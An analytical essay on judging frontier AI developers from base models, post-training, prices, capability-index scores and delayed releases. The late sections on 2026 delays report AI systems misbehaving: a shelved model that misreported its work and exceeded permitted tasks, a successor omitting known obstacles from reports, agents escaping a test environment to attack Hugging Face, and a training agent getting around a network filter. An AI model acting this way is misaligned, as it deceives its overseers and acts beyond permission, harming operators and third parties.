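### How the guesses have turned out

Before GPT-5 came out, the AI Futures Project forecast that it would be GPT-4.5, or a new base model of similar size, with a lot of post-training. The group guessed that OpenAI would spend about $2 billion on computing power for the model. If 20% of that went to post-training, the rest would pay for a base two to three times the size of GPT-4.5. If 50% did, the base could be about the size of GPT-4.5, and if 90% did, it would have to be smaller. The group thought the 50% split slightly more likely than the others.

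GPT-5 launched in August 2025 at $10 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 had cost $150. Under the group's rule that similar prices imply similar sizes, GPT-5 was much closer in size to GPT-4o than to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The forecast was almost certainly wrong about size, mainly because of its assumptions about OpenAI's budget and plans. The price rule gave the right indication once GPT-5's price was known.

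OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5 shares GPT-4o's base model, and analysts disagreed about it even after the release. In one online discussion, a participant put the chance at 4% to 5%, while another thought it likely enough to propose a bet. Those who doubted that the base was shared argued that OpenAI had had 15 months and ample money to pretrain something better. Those who thought it was shared pointed out that GPT-5's scores without reasoning were suspiciously close to those of the older models.

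GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, was the model code-named Spud, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed after the release. One independent analyst had at first doubted this. A press report on 24 March had said that Spud had recently finished pretraining, and a month seemed too short for post-training and safety tests. GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens also seemed low for the very large model the analyst expected, since Anthropic charged $125 for Claude Mythos.

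The same analyst had allowed that the press report might be misleading about the timing, and did better on the models' sizes. In April 2026 the analyst guessed that GPT-5.2 was larger than GPT-5 and that GPT-5.5 was larger again. OpenAI's EU summaries, published three months later, support the idea that both had new base models, although they don't give parameter counts.

These cases are too few to give a success rate. Price seems to have been a fairly good way to separate networks of very different sizes, but a poor way to tell whether two models of similar size share a base. Guesses about schedules and budgets did worse.

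### Models built on another company's base

Any company can start from an open-weight model and add its own post-training, so a new product may have a base pretrained by another company. Sometimes the developer says so, as Microsoft does with MAI-DS-R1, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026 without mentioning where the base came from. A user soon found a model identifier in the editor's network traffic that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Such an identifier is strong evidence when it is genuine, but it could also be left over from testing or refer to a different model that the product sometimes uses. The matter was settled when Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open base and a co-founder admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

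Cognition, another coding company, announced its SWE-2.1 model in late November 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news aggregator, cites a report in The New Stack that Cognition trained the model with reinforcement learning on an open-weight base from Moonshot. The aggregator's summary doesn't name the Moonshot model.

A high score for a product built on another company's base model reflects the work of both companies. Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Those shares don't measure how much credit each company deserves, because all of Cursor's training depended on the general knowledge already in Moonshot's base. Running Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the same harness and comparing their scores is a better way to measure Cursor's contribution. Any improvement over Kimi is evidence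 of Cursor's skill at post-training, and Kimi's own score is evidence of Moonshot's standing. The comparison doesn't show whether Cursor could pretrain a competitive base itself.

An index that counts Moonshot, Cursor and Cognition as three separate developers could make the field look more crowded than it is, because all three companies' results may depend on Moonshot's pretraining. Delays at Moonshot may also affect the other two. AIAIAI.FYI carries a Reuters report that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, may be late, which could delay products from companies that planned to build on it.

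## What a release on an old or new base model says about its developer

A developer that gets a strong new model out of an old base model has shown that it is good at post-training, but not that it can pretrain a better base. The contribution of each stage is easiest to see in open-weight models, because their developers often publish what they started from and what they added.

### Post-training on DeepSeek's V3 base

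DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 2024 and built R1, V3.1 and V3.2 on the same network over the following year. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) and post-training took 5,000, or about 0.2% as much. DeepSeek therefore had a lot of room to improve the model through later training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the cleanest comparison. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3's base using only reinforcement learning. The grader checked only whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base stayed the same, so the whole gain came from reinforcement learning. But the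 raw base model had never learned to answer questions in a fixed format, so the same training would probably have improved a finished product less.

The models DeepSeek released for general use show a more typical pattern. DeepSeek reported the scores below in its V3.1 model card and in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). V3-0324 and R1-0528 are updates from March and May 2025. V3.1 came out that August and V3.2 in December.

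| Test | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1, reasoning off | V3.1, reasoning on | V3.2, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.2 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 51.3 | 87.5 | 49.8 | 88.4 | 93.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 45.4 | 44.6 | 66.0 | not given | 73.1 |

The software score rose by 28 points in about eight months, while the general knowledge score rose by only four. Reasoning training had produced most of the maths gain by May, but it did not improve software repair until DeepSeek also trained its models to use tools. So a developer can make very large gains on an old base model, but mostly in what it trains for.

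DeepSeek also used far more compute for post-training in later releases. By V3.2, it exceeded 10% of the compute used for pretraining. If that refers to V3's original pretraining, it is more than 266,000 GPU hours, at least 50 times the 5,000 hours for V3 a year earlier. The real increase may be smaller, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1 models and the 5,000 hours probably don't include training those models.

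The base also changed somewhat. DeepSeek trained it on another 839 billion tokens for V3.1, mostly to help it handle long documents, and on about 946 billion more for V3.2, which together equal 12% of the original 14.8 trillion. The extra training for V3.2 taught the network a form of attention that needs less compute, in which each token draws on 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. To check for harm, DeepSeek gave the old and new versions identical post-training, and human voters rated them nearly equally. The new attention therefore saved money without making the model better, and the improvement in V3.2's final version must have come mainly from post-training. For V3.1, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from post-training and how much from the extra training of the base.

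### When more pretraining on an old base helps

Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and expected extra pretraining to improve the model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining Kimi on a large dataset that was mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks before starting reinforcement learning.

Cursor tested the idea on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It continued pretraining the model with small, medium and large amounts of computing power, then applied reinforcement learning to each version. It measured each version's perplexity on code, which is lower when the model predicts the code better. Cursor reports that the gains from continued pretraining carried over into better results after reinforcement learning.

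This differs from V3.2, where nearly a trillion extra tokens made no visible difference, but the two companies had different aims. DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism and used the same mix of long documents as before, while Cursor added a great deal of material on the subject it cared about. Further pretraining on an old base can evidently improve a model if it learns something useful from the new data. Part of the gain in a release "on an old base" may therefore come from pretraining, and a developer that does this well has some of the skills it would need for a full pretraining run.

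These cases are weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. DeepSeek started with almost no post-training, so its early gains came easily, and a company that already spends heavily on post-training should expect smaller gains from additional spending. DeepSeek also didn't pretrain a second, better base in the same year, so nobody can compare its gains with what a new base would have added.

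A comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google says does not modify any earlier model, may show what DeepSeek's old base lacked. DeepSeek trained a variant of V3.2, called Speciale, only on reasoning and let it write much longer answers. Speciale beat Gemini by 99.2% to 97.5% on a hard maths competition and matched it on competitive programming, though it used 77,000 tokens per programming problem to Gemini's 22,000. It trailed Gemini on the two tests that depend more on knowledge, by 85.7% to 91.9% on GPQA Diamond and by 30.6% to 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, while using about twice as many tokens. More reasoning closed the gap in maths and programming, where a model can work out the answer, but not on the knowledge tests. The old base may be the reason, although the two models differ in many other ways, including size and training data.

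### Why GPT-5 probably used less computing power than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had far more money but faced the same choice between pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI chose to focus on post-training a smaller model.

Epoch explains that until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining than for post-training. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost only another $4 million. Epoch estimates that with the new methods for training reasoning models, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, despite costing far less.

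Epoch also estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In the example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match the original $202 million, a saving of about 89%. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and Epoch says it varies with the benchmark. DeepSeek's results suggest that extra reasoning should replace more pretraining in maths than in recalling facts.

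This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a cheaper model, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model because it has to attempt every task itself. OpenAI also needed suitable training tasks, which take time to make, and it was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. Epoch's account is plausible, but it rests on estimates of figures OpenAI has never published and on guesses about the company's reasons.

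The estimate covers only the final training run, which can be smaller even when a company is investing more overall. OpenAI's total spending on computing power for research, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5.

The advantage of post-training was also bound to shrink. Epoch cites an estimate that this kind of training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, and tripling it is no longer cheap. Epoch therefore expected developers to return to larger pretraining runs, and GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-4.5.

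### Weak pretraining or scarce chips

By late 2025 OpenAI had spent more than a year near the top of the rankings with models that many analysts thought shared an old base. One explanation was that OpenAI had trouble pretraining a better base. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7*, a 28 November article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, "broadly deployed" frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024.

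OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger network than GPT-4o, in February 2025, so the claim is true only if that training run counts as unsuccessful or GPT-4.5 counts as not broadly deployed. The claim appears in an article about the strengths of Google's own chips, as a contrast with Google, which successfully trained Gemini 3 on them. The article gives no evidence for the claim at that point. SemiAnalysis has good sources in the chip industry, so the claim deserves some weight, but a reader can't check it.

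The other explanation is that OpenAI could have pretrained a much larger model but had better uses for its chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thinks the next full step in pretraining, a run of 10²⁷ calculations, would have used about half of them for three months. By another estimate in the article, OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to serve its users. On those figures, only about 6% would have been left for experiments and all other training. The article's author helped edit Epoch's post and used it as a main source, so the article is not independent support for Epoch's account.

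The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was weak at pretraining, its rivals would pull ahead once post-training on the old base stopped improving its models. If it was short of chips, it would still gain from moving to a new base, so a strong model on an old base was a reason to expect further improvement from OpenAI.

| What to watch | If the developer is weak at pretraining | If it is short of computing power |
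|---|---|---|
| After new data centres open | New bases come late or are hardly better | New bases follow and are stronger |
| Rivals with similar resources | They keep moving to better bases | They also hold back |
| Scores with reasoning turned off | They stay flat | They rise when the new base arrives |

Later events mostly support a shortage of computing power as the explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 13 days after the SemiAnalysis article, then GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to its EU summaries, none of the three modifies an earlier model, so OpenAI probably released three new bases in nine months. If GPT-5.2 did have a new base, that base must already have existed when SemiAnalysis published its claim. Astra then took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which a company with a lasting weakness in pretraining would have struggled to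 do.

Rivals had also avoided large increases in training computing power for a while. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much of it as GPT-4 had. Developers that did more pretraining didn't clearly get better models. Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

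None of this rules out a failed run at OpenAI in 2024 or 2025. You thinks OpenAI was badly disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. OpenAI may have had both a poor run and too few chips to try again quickly. The later releases show only that whatever went wrong did not last.

### An argument from model size

In April 2026, an independent analyst argued that OpenAI's strength on a small model was a reason to expect it to take the lead. The argument has three premises:

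1. GPT-5.4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6.
2. GPT-5.4 was probably a much smaller network than Opus 4.6.
3. The methods behind GPT-5.4 would produce a stronger model if OpenAI applied them to a larger base.

An OpenAI model as large as Opus should therefore be better than Opus. OpenAI would not need a bigger one to have the best model in the world, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March he hoped to have.

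The ECI supports the first premise. In the scores used for the early 2026 lags, Opus 4.6 is at about 155, the standard GPT-5.4 at about 156 and GPT-5.4 Pro at about 158. The one-point difference between Opus 4.6 and the standard GPT-5.4 is well within the error. However, Claude models tend to do better in software engineering than their general scores suggest, so Anthropic could lead in coding despite a tie on the index.

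The second premise is the weakest. Neither company has published the size of its models, so the main evidence of size is price. GPT-5.4 cost $15 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, cost $25. That difference could come from profit margins or cheaper chips. If the two networks were equally large, GPT-5.4's score would not be evidence of a hidden advantage, and the conclusion would not follow.

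GPT-4.5 was a recent counterexample to the third premise, a larger OpenAI base model that did not lead to a better product. But OpenAI made GPT-4.5 before its methods for reasoning training were mature, and according to Epoch, OpenAI lacked the time and computing power to apply them at that scale. By 2026 OpenAI had newer Nvidia systems that run large models much faster, which removed part of the obstacle.

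Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is good evidence for the third premise. It cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.7, so it was probably a much larger network, and Anthropic calculated that its ECI gain equaled more than eight months of ordinary progress. But it also weakens the conclusion, because Anthropic was already using it internally in late February. The argument therefore compared OpenAI's next model with one that Anthropic had already surpassed.

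GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April with a new base and at twice GPT-5.4's price, which is consistent with a larger network. At the end of May, GPT-5.5 Pro was about three ECI points ahead of Anthropic's best public model. This lead only weakly supports the argument, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already been about two and a half points ahead of Opus 4.6 in March without a larger base. By the scores available then, the new model added little to OpenAI's lead over the models Anthropic was selling. Epoch's September table raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by 2.4 points, so the first figures may have understated the gain.

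The analyst had also thought that a still larger model, Spud, might follow and overtake Mythos, but Spud turned out to be GPT-5.5 itself.

Anthropic's Fable 5 was about level with GPT-5.5 Pro in June. GPT-6 Astra led narrowly in September, but by October it was tied for first with Claude Opus 5.5. The analyst was right that OpenAI could produce the best public model, but each lead was small and Anthropic matched it within months. A forecaster who accepted all three premises would still have had to estimate what Anthropic was about to release.

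### OpenAI's gains with and without a new base

If new base models mattered much more than post-training, OpenAI's scores should have jumped when it changed the base model. In one edition of the ECI, the steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 were as follows.

| Step | Base model | Gain in points | Months between releases | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | Probably new | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
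| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Probably the same | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Very probably new | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The step without a new base was as large as one of the two steps with a new base, and its gain per month matched the other's. GPT-5.5 stands out only in gain per month (the last column), partly because of the release timing. OpenAI must have begun pretraining GPT-5.5 long before it released GPT-5.4, so dividing the gain by the seven weeks between the releases counts much earlier work as if it were done in those weeks.

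The differences are also too small for the scores to detect. The last two steps share GPT-5.4, and the difference between them is

(GPT-5.5 − GPT-5.4) − (GPT-5.4 − GPT-5.2) = GPT-5.5 − 2 × GPT-5.4 + GPT-5.2.

If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the standard deviation of this difference is 1.8 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or 4.4 points. It is still 3.1 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The equal steps in the table would therefore not be surprising even if the true gain from GPT-5.5's new base were several points larger or smaller than the gain from GPT-5.4's post-training. The first step is 3.3 points in Epoch's September table, down from 3.8.

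OpenAI's largest recent gain may have come without a new base model. GPT-5 scored 12.5 points more than GPT-4.1, and if the guesses about its origins are right, nearly all of that gain came from reasoning training on an old base. Google's gains have been smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google describes as based on Gemini 3 Pro, came three months later and scored only 1.6 points more in the September table. How much a developer improves an old base seems to depend more on whether it has a new method to apply than on the base's age.

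### Why the first release on a new base may understate it

A new base usually replaces one that the developer has been improving for a year or more. Suppose Alder's old base scores 150 with minimal post-training, and three rounds of further training add 6, 3 and 1.5 points, so its current model scores 160.5. Alder then pretrains a new base that scores 155 with minimal post-training. It releases the new model after one round of further training, at 161. The public sees a gain of half a point, although the new base is five points better. After two more rounds, the new model scores 165.5, five points above the old one.

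Developers may release a new base model before they have finished developing it. Reinforcement learning is slower on a larger network, and the methods and tasks that worked on the old model may need changes. A rival's launch can force an early release. Developers may also limit how long a new model reasons because it is expensive to serve.

DeepSeek's V3, for example, showed little of what its base model could do when it was first released. GPT-6 may be another example. Astra scored 166 in September 2026, and OpenAI's best model reached about 174 in November, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a rise of about eight points in two and a half months, more than twice the usual pace. The names suggest that the two Astra models share a base, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and some of the rise may come from changes in the index.

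The first release on a new base can also make that base look better than it is. Developers often introduce new post-training methods at the same time, and outsiders may credit the base with improvements that came from those methods. Outsiders also see only the bases that worked, because a company can withhold a new base that fails to beat its old model and try again. Public releases therefore make new bases look more reliable than they are.

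For a forecaster, a disappointing first model on a new base is therefore weaker evidence against its developer than an equally disappointing fourth model on an old base. In the example, a fourth round on Alder's old base might add less than a point, while later rounds on the new base would add another 4.5.

### Whether changes from pretraining last longer

A gain that lasts matters more to a forecast a year ahead than one that the next release may undo. Amin claims that changes in pretraining are permanent, while changes in post-training can reverse with the next release. The claim concerns the balance between a developer's coding and science scores, not how good its models are overall. Amin calculates the balance as

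science score − (0.513 × coding score + 46.4),

where the part in brackets is the science score that a model's coding score predicts. A positive result means that a model is stronger in science than expected.

The main evidence for permanence is DeepSeek, whose balance fell from +11.2 for V2.5 to +8.0 for V3, +2.2 for R1 and −4.7 for V3.2. Amin attributes the fall to changes in pretraining. But R1 and V3.2 were both built on V3's base, so 12.7 points of the 15.9-point fall came after DeepSeek had pretrained that base, mainly through post-training. DeepSeek's next model, V4 Pro, moved back to +2.3. If V4 Pro has a new base, as Amin assumes, then a shift produced mainly by post-training lasted for several releases and new pretraining reversed it, which is nearly the opposite of the claim.

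Some of the scores also look wrong. Amin gives V3 75.9% on the science test, but DeepSeek reports only 68.4% for V3-0324, its improved successor. Amin's coding score for R1 matches DeepSeek's figure for R1-0528, but the science score is almost ten points below that model's. With DeepSeek's figures, the balance is −1.3 for V3-0324, +11.7 for R1-0528, −5.4 for V3.1 with reasoning off and −1.5 for V3.2. These four models share one base, but their balance moves up and down by as much as 17 points. Post-training can evidently change a model's balance a great deal, but these figures no longer show a steady trend.

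The evidence that post-training shifts reverse comes from Anthropic's models and is also weak. Amin treats the move from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was much stronger in coding, to the more balanced Claude Opus 4.6 as a recovery. But the two models belong to different product lines, came out in the same month, and probably have different base models. Opus did not undo anything Anthropic had done to Sonnet. Amin's method is also somewhat circular, because it treats the persistence of a shift as a sign that the shift came from pretraining.

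The idea could still be right for other reasons. Every later model built on a base inherits what the base learned in pretraining, and a rival may need months of work on tens of thousands of chips to match a better base. Post-training methods can spread faster. For example, DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and published the method it used.

A developer's post-training methods also carry over to later models. DeepSeek used the same reinforcement learning algorithm for R1 and V3.2, and it can train any later base on the thousands of practice tasks it built for V3.2. No one has yet measured whether leads from a new base last longer than leads from post-training. OpenAI has released only two or three new bases since GPT-5, all within nine months, which is too few to tell.

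## Models that exist before, or without, a public release

A developer's staff usually have a model for weeks or months before the public does. The wait depends on how long the developer tests the model, whom it is willing to give access, and whether it has enough chips to serve everyone. Some models are never released. Public scores therefore lag behind each developer's actual standing, and the lag differs between companies.

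### Documented cases

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Release | Known interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | December 2024, when OpenAI showed it | A different model called o3, April 2025 | About four months, but between two models |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, early version | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, work under way | 3 September 2026, some businesses first | At least 27 days |
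| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tested by 28 September 2026 | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | In use before release, no known date | 17 November 2026 | Unknown |

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with high scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. In February 2025 it said it would not release the model separately, but in April it released a model called o3 after all. The new model's ARC-AGI scores were much lower, and OpenAI confirmed to the test's organisers that it was not the model they had tested in December. The AI Futures Project calculated that the December version had made 1,024 attempts at each task and used about 100 times as much computing power as the April one. The December version was probably too expensive to sell. Its scores showed what OpenAI's methods could achieve with almost no limit on spending, so anyone who treated the announcement as a release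 would have overestimated how capable OpenAI's released models were.

The dates are clearest for Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic published them in the model's system card. Anthropic expected from training that the model would be very capable, so for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before opening it to staff. Outsiders had little chance of knowing about the model, because the strongest one in Anthropic's most recent risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The public did not get Claude Fable 5 until 9 June. Anthropic (2026) describes it as one of two configurations of a new model.

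GPT-6 Astra existed at least 27 days before its rollout began. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was pausing some work on the model because it might be dangerously good at hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The rollout began on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Not all of the 27 days were spent on testing, since OpenAI's latest training data for Astra dates from 6 August.

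### How testing time changes a ranking

Suppose Alder and Birch are equally able and both finish a model that scores 160 on 1 January. Alder tests its model for one month and Birch for four, so the public sees Alder reach 160 on 1 February and Birch on 1 May. In months,

visible lag = lag in ability + difference in delay,

which here is 0 + 3. If both companies improve by 15 points a year and always wait this long, Birch's newest public model will reflect work three months older than Alder's, a difference of 3.75 points.

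With the measurement errors typical of recent Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores, a lead of 3.75 points has about a 93% chance of being real, but only as a difference between the two public models, not between the developers. More benchmarks would make the measurement more precise, but it would still compare only the public models. Averaging over a release cycle doesn't help either, because Birch releases late every time and would look one month behind even if it were two months ahead in ability.

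The effect is smaller if Birch keeps improving the model during the four months and releases the latest version. It disappears if both companies wait equally long.

### Spring 2026 by date of internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model at about 160 on the ECI by June 2026. Which company got there first depends on which date counts.

| Date that counts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First known or likely internal use | 24 February (Mythos Preview, early version) | Probably between 24 March and 23 April (GPT-5.5) |
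| First outside customers | 7 April (Mythos Preview) | 23 April (GPT-5.5) |
| General release | 9 June (Fable 5) | 23 April (GPT-5.5) |

OpenAI was 47 days ahead by general release, but Anthropic was probably four to eight weeks ahead by internal use. The second estimate assumes that GPT-5.5 had only just finished pretraining on 24 March, as the press reported.

This reversal holds only if Mythos Preview was as good as the two public models. Anthropic's figure of more than eight months' progress equals at least ten points, and adding those to Claude Opus 4.6's score of 155 gives at least 165. Mythos Preview's true score was probably lower, since the newer Fable 5 scored only 161 in June, although safeguards may have lowered Fable 5's score. But even a score of 161 would have put Mythos Preview three points above GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model in March, when Anthropic ranked third based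 on public models.

The early version that Anthropic's staff received in February may also have been weaker than the finished one. If only the finished model counts, Anthropic may have had it as late as 7 April, and OpenAI could have been up to two weeks ahead. The internal dates therefore make an Anthropic lead likely in early spring, but they don't prove that it lasted until GPT-5.5 came out.

### When a delay is a sign of weakness

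On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (AFP, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar".

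There is a good case that OpenAI cancelled the release out of caution. It named specific faults, and the UK AI Security Institute had found related ones in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found that model more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Cancelling was also embarrassing, because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement.

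The case for weakness starts with customers, who need a model to follow instructions and report honestly on its work. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but had not kept it within its limits while doing so. A rival that could do both would be ahead in a way that the ECI doesn't measure. The test results also came from OpenAI, and safety is a more flattering reason to cancel a model than poor performance.

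OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 50 days later and tied for first place on the ECI, which is evidence against a serious weakness in capability. It may be a repaired version of the shelved model, because Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep that model's base for more reinforcement learning. If so, the repair was incomplete, because OpenAI found, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The shelving is better evidence of a problem with controlling models than with making them more capable.

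Weakness is a more natural explanation for why Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, because the company was already slipping on the ECI.

A developer may also withhold a model because it is too capable, which is a sign of strength. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld out of a general worry about what it might do. Anthropic says its formal safety policy did not require the restriction, so outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy. The model was also expensive to run, and a shortage of chips may have made the decision easier.

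Other delays result from limited computing capacity or government restrictions, and are evidence of neither weakness nor caution. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI needed more computing capacity before it could offer GPT-6 Astra widely, which it expected to do within days. The article also reports that the US government had limited the rollout of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on security grounds. Such a restriction delays public access to a model the company has already built.

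Disclosure matters too, because a developer that quietly abandons a bad model will look more reliable than one that explains every cancellation.

### The pauses of 2026

Withholding a finished model doesn't reduce a developer's ability to build the next one, but pausing training can set the developer back. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, attributes the first pause to Astra's possible hacking ability and to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026) reports that the attackers were unreleased models other than Astra. The incident revealed that OpenAI had more than one advanced model that the public could not see.

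OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run remained on hold after that, and many other jobs had to wait for more secure systems. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

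The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

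At 15 points a year, a company that made no progress for two weeks would lose 0.6 points, or 1.25 if it made none for a month. Losses of this size are hard to detect on the ECI, and OpenAI's best score rose by about eight points that autumn. The pauses may still have done harm, though. OpenAI had probably finished most of GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining before either pause, since TecAdmin gives the model a knowledge cutoff of 18 May 2026. Any harm to pretraining research would appear in models due in 2027.

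The new safety rules may have a longer-lasting effect than the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases. If rivals don't adopt similar rules, OpenAI will be in Birch's position, and its public models will increasingly understate its ability. Its own staff can benefit from a model before its release. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier.

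### OpenAI's measure of prediction loss

Developers rarely publish results from pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some of the company's pretraining results on 22 November 2026 (date from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that all developers report how well their base models predict text, and that they agree not to pass certain levels until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He did not suggest a first limit or a date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

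The measure is the same average that pretraining tries to reduce, but calculated on text kept out of the training data. For a test text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens),

where p is the model's probability for the correct token. L is the log-perplexity, or loss, and e^L is the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of company code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it.

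The last two columns below follow from the published losses if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The typical probability is the geometric mean, e^(−L), where L is the loss.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
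| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

There is some independent evidence that loss predicts ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold. But all these models used the same tokenizer and the same collection of training text, whereas rival companies use different ones.

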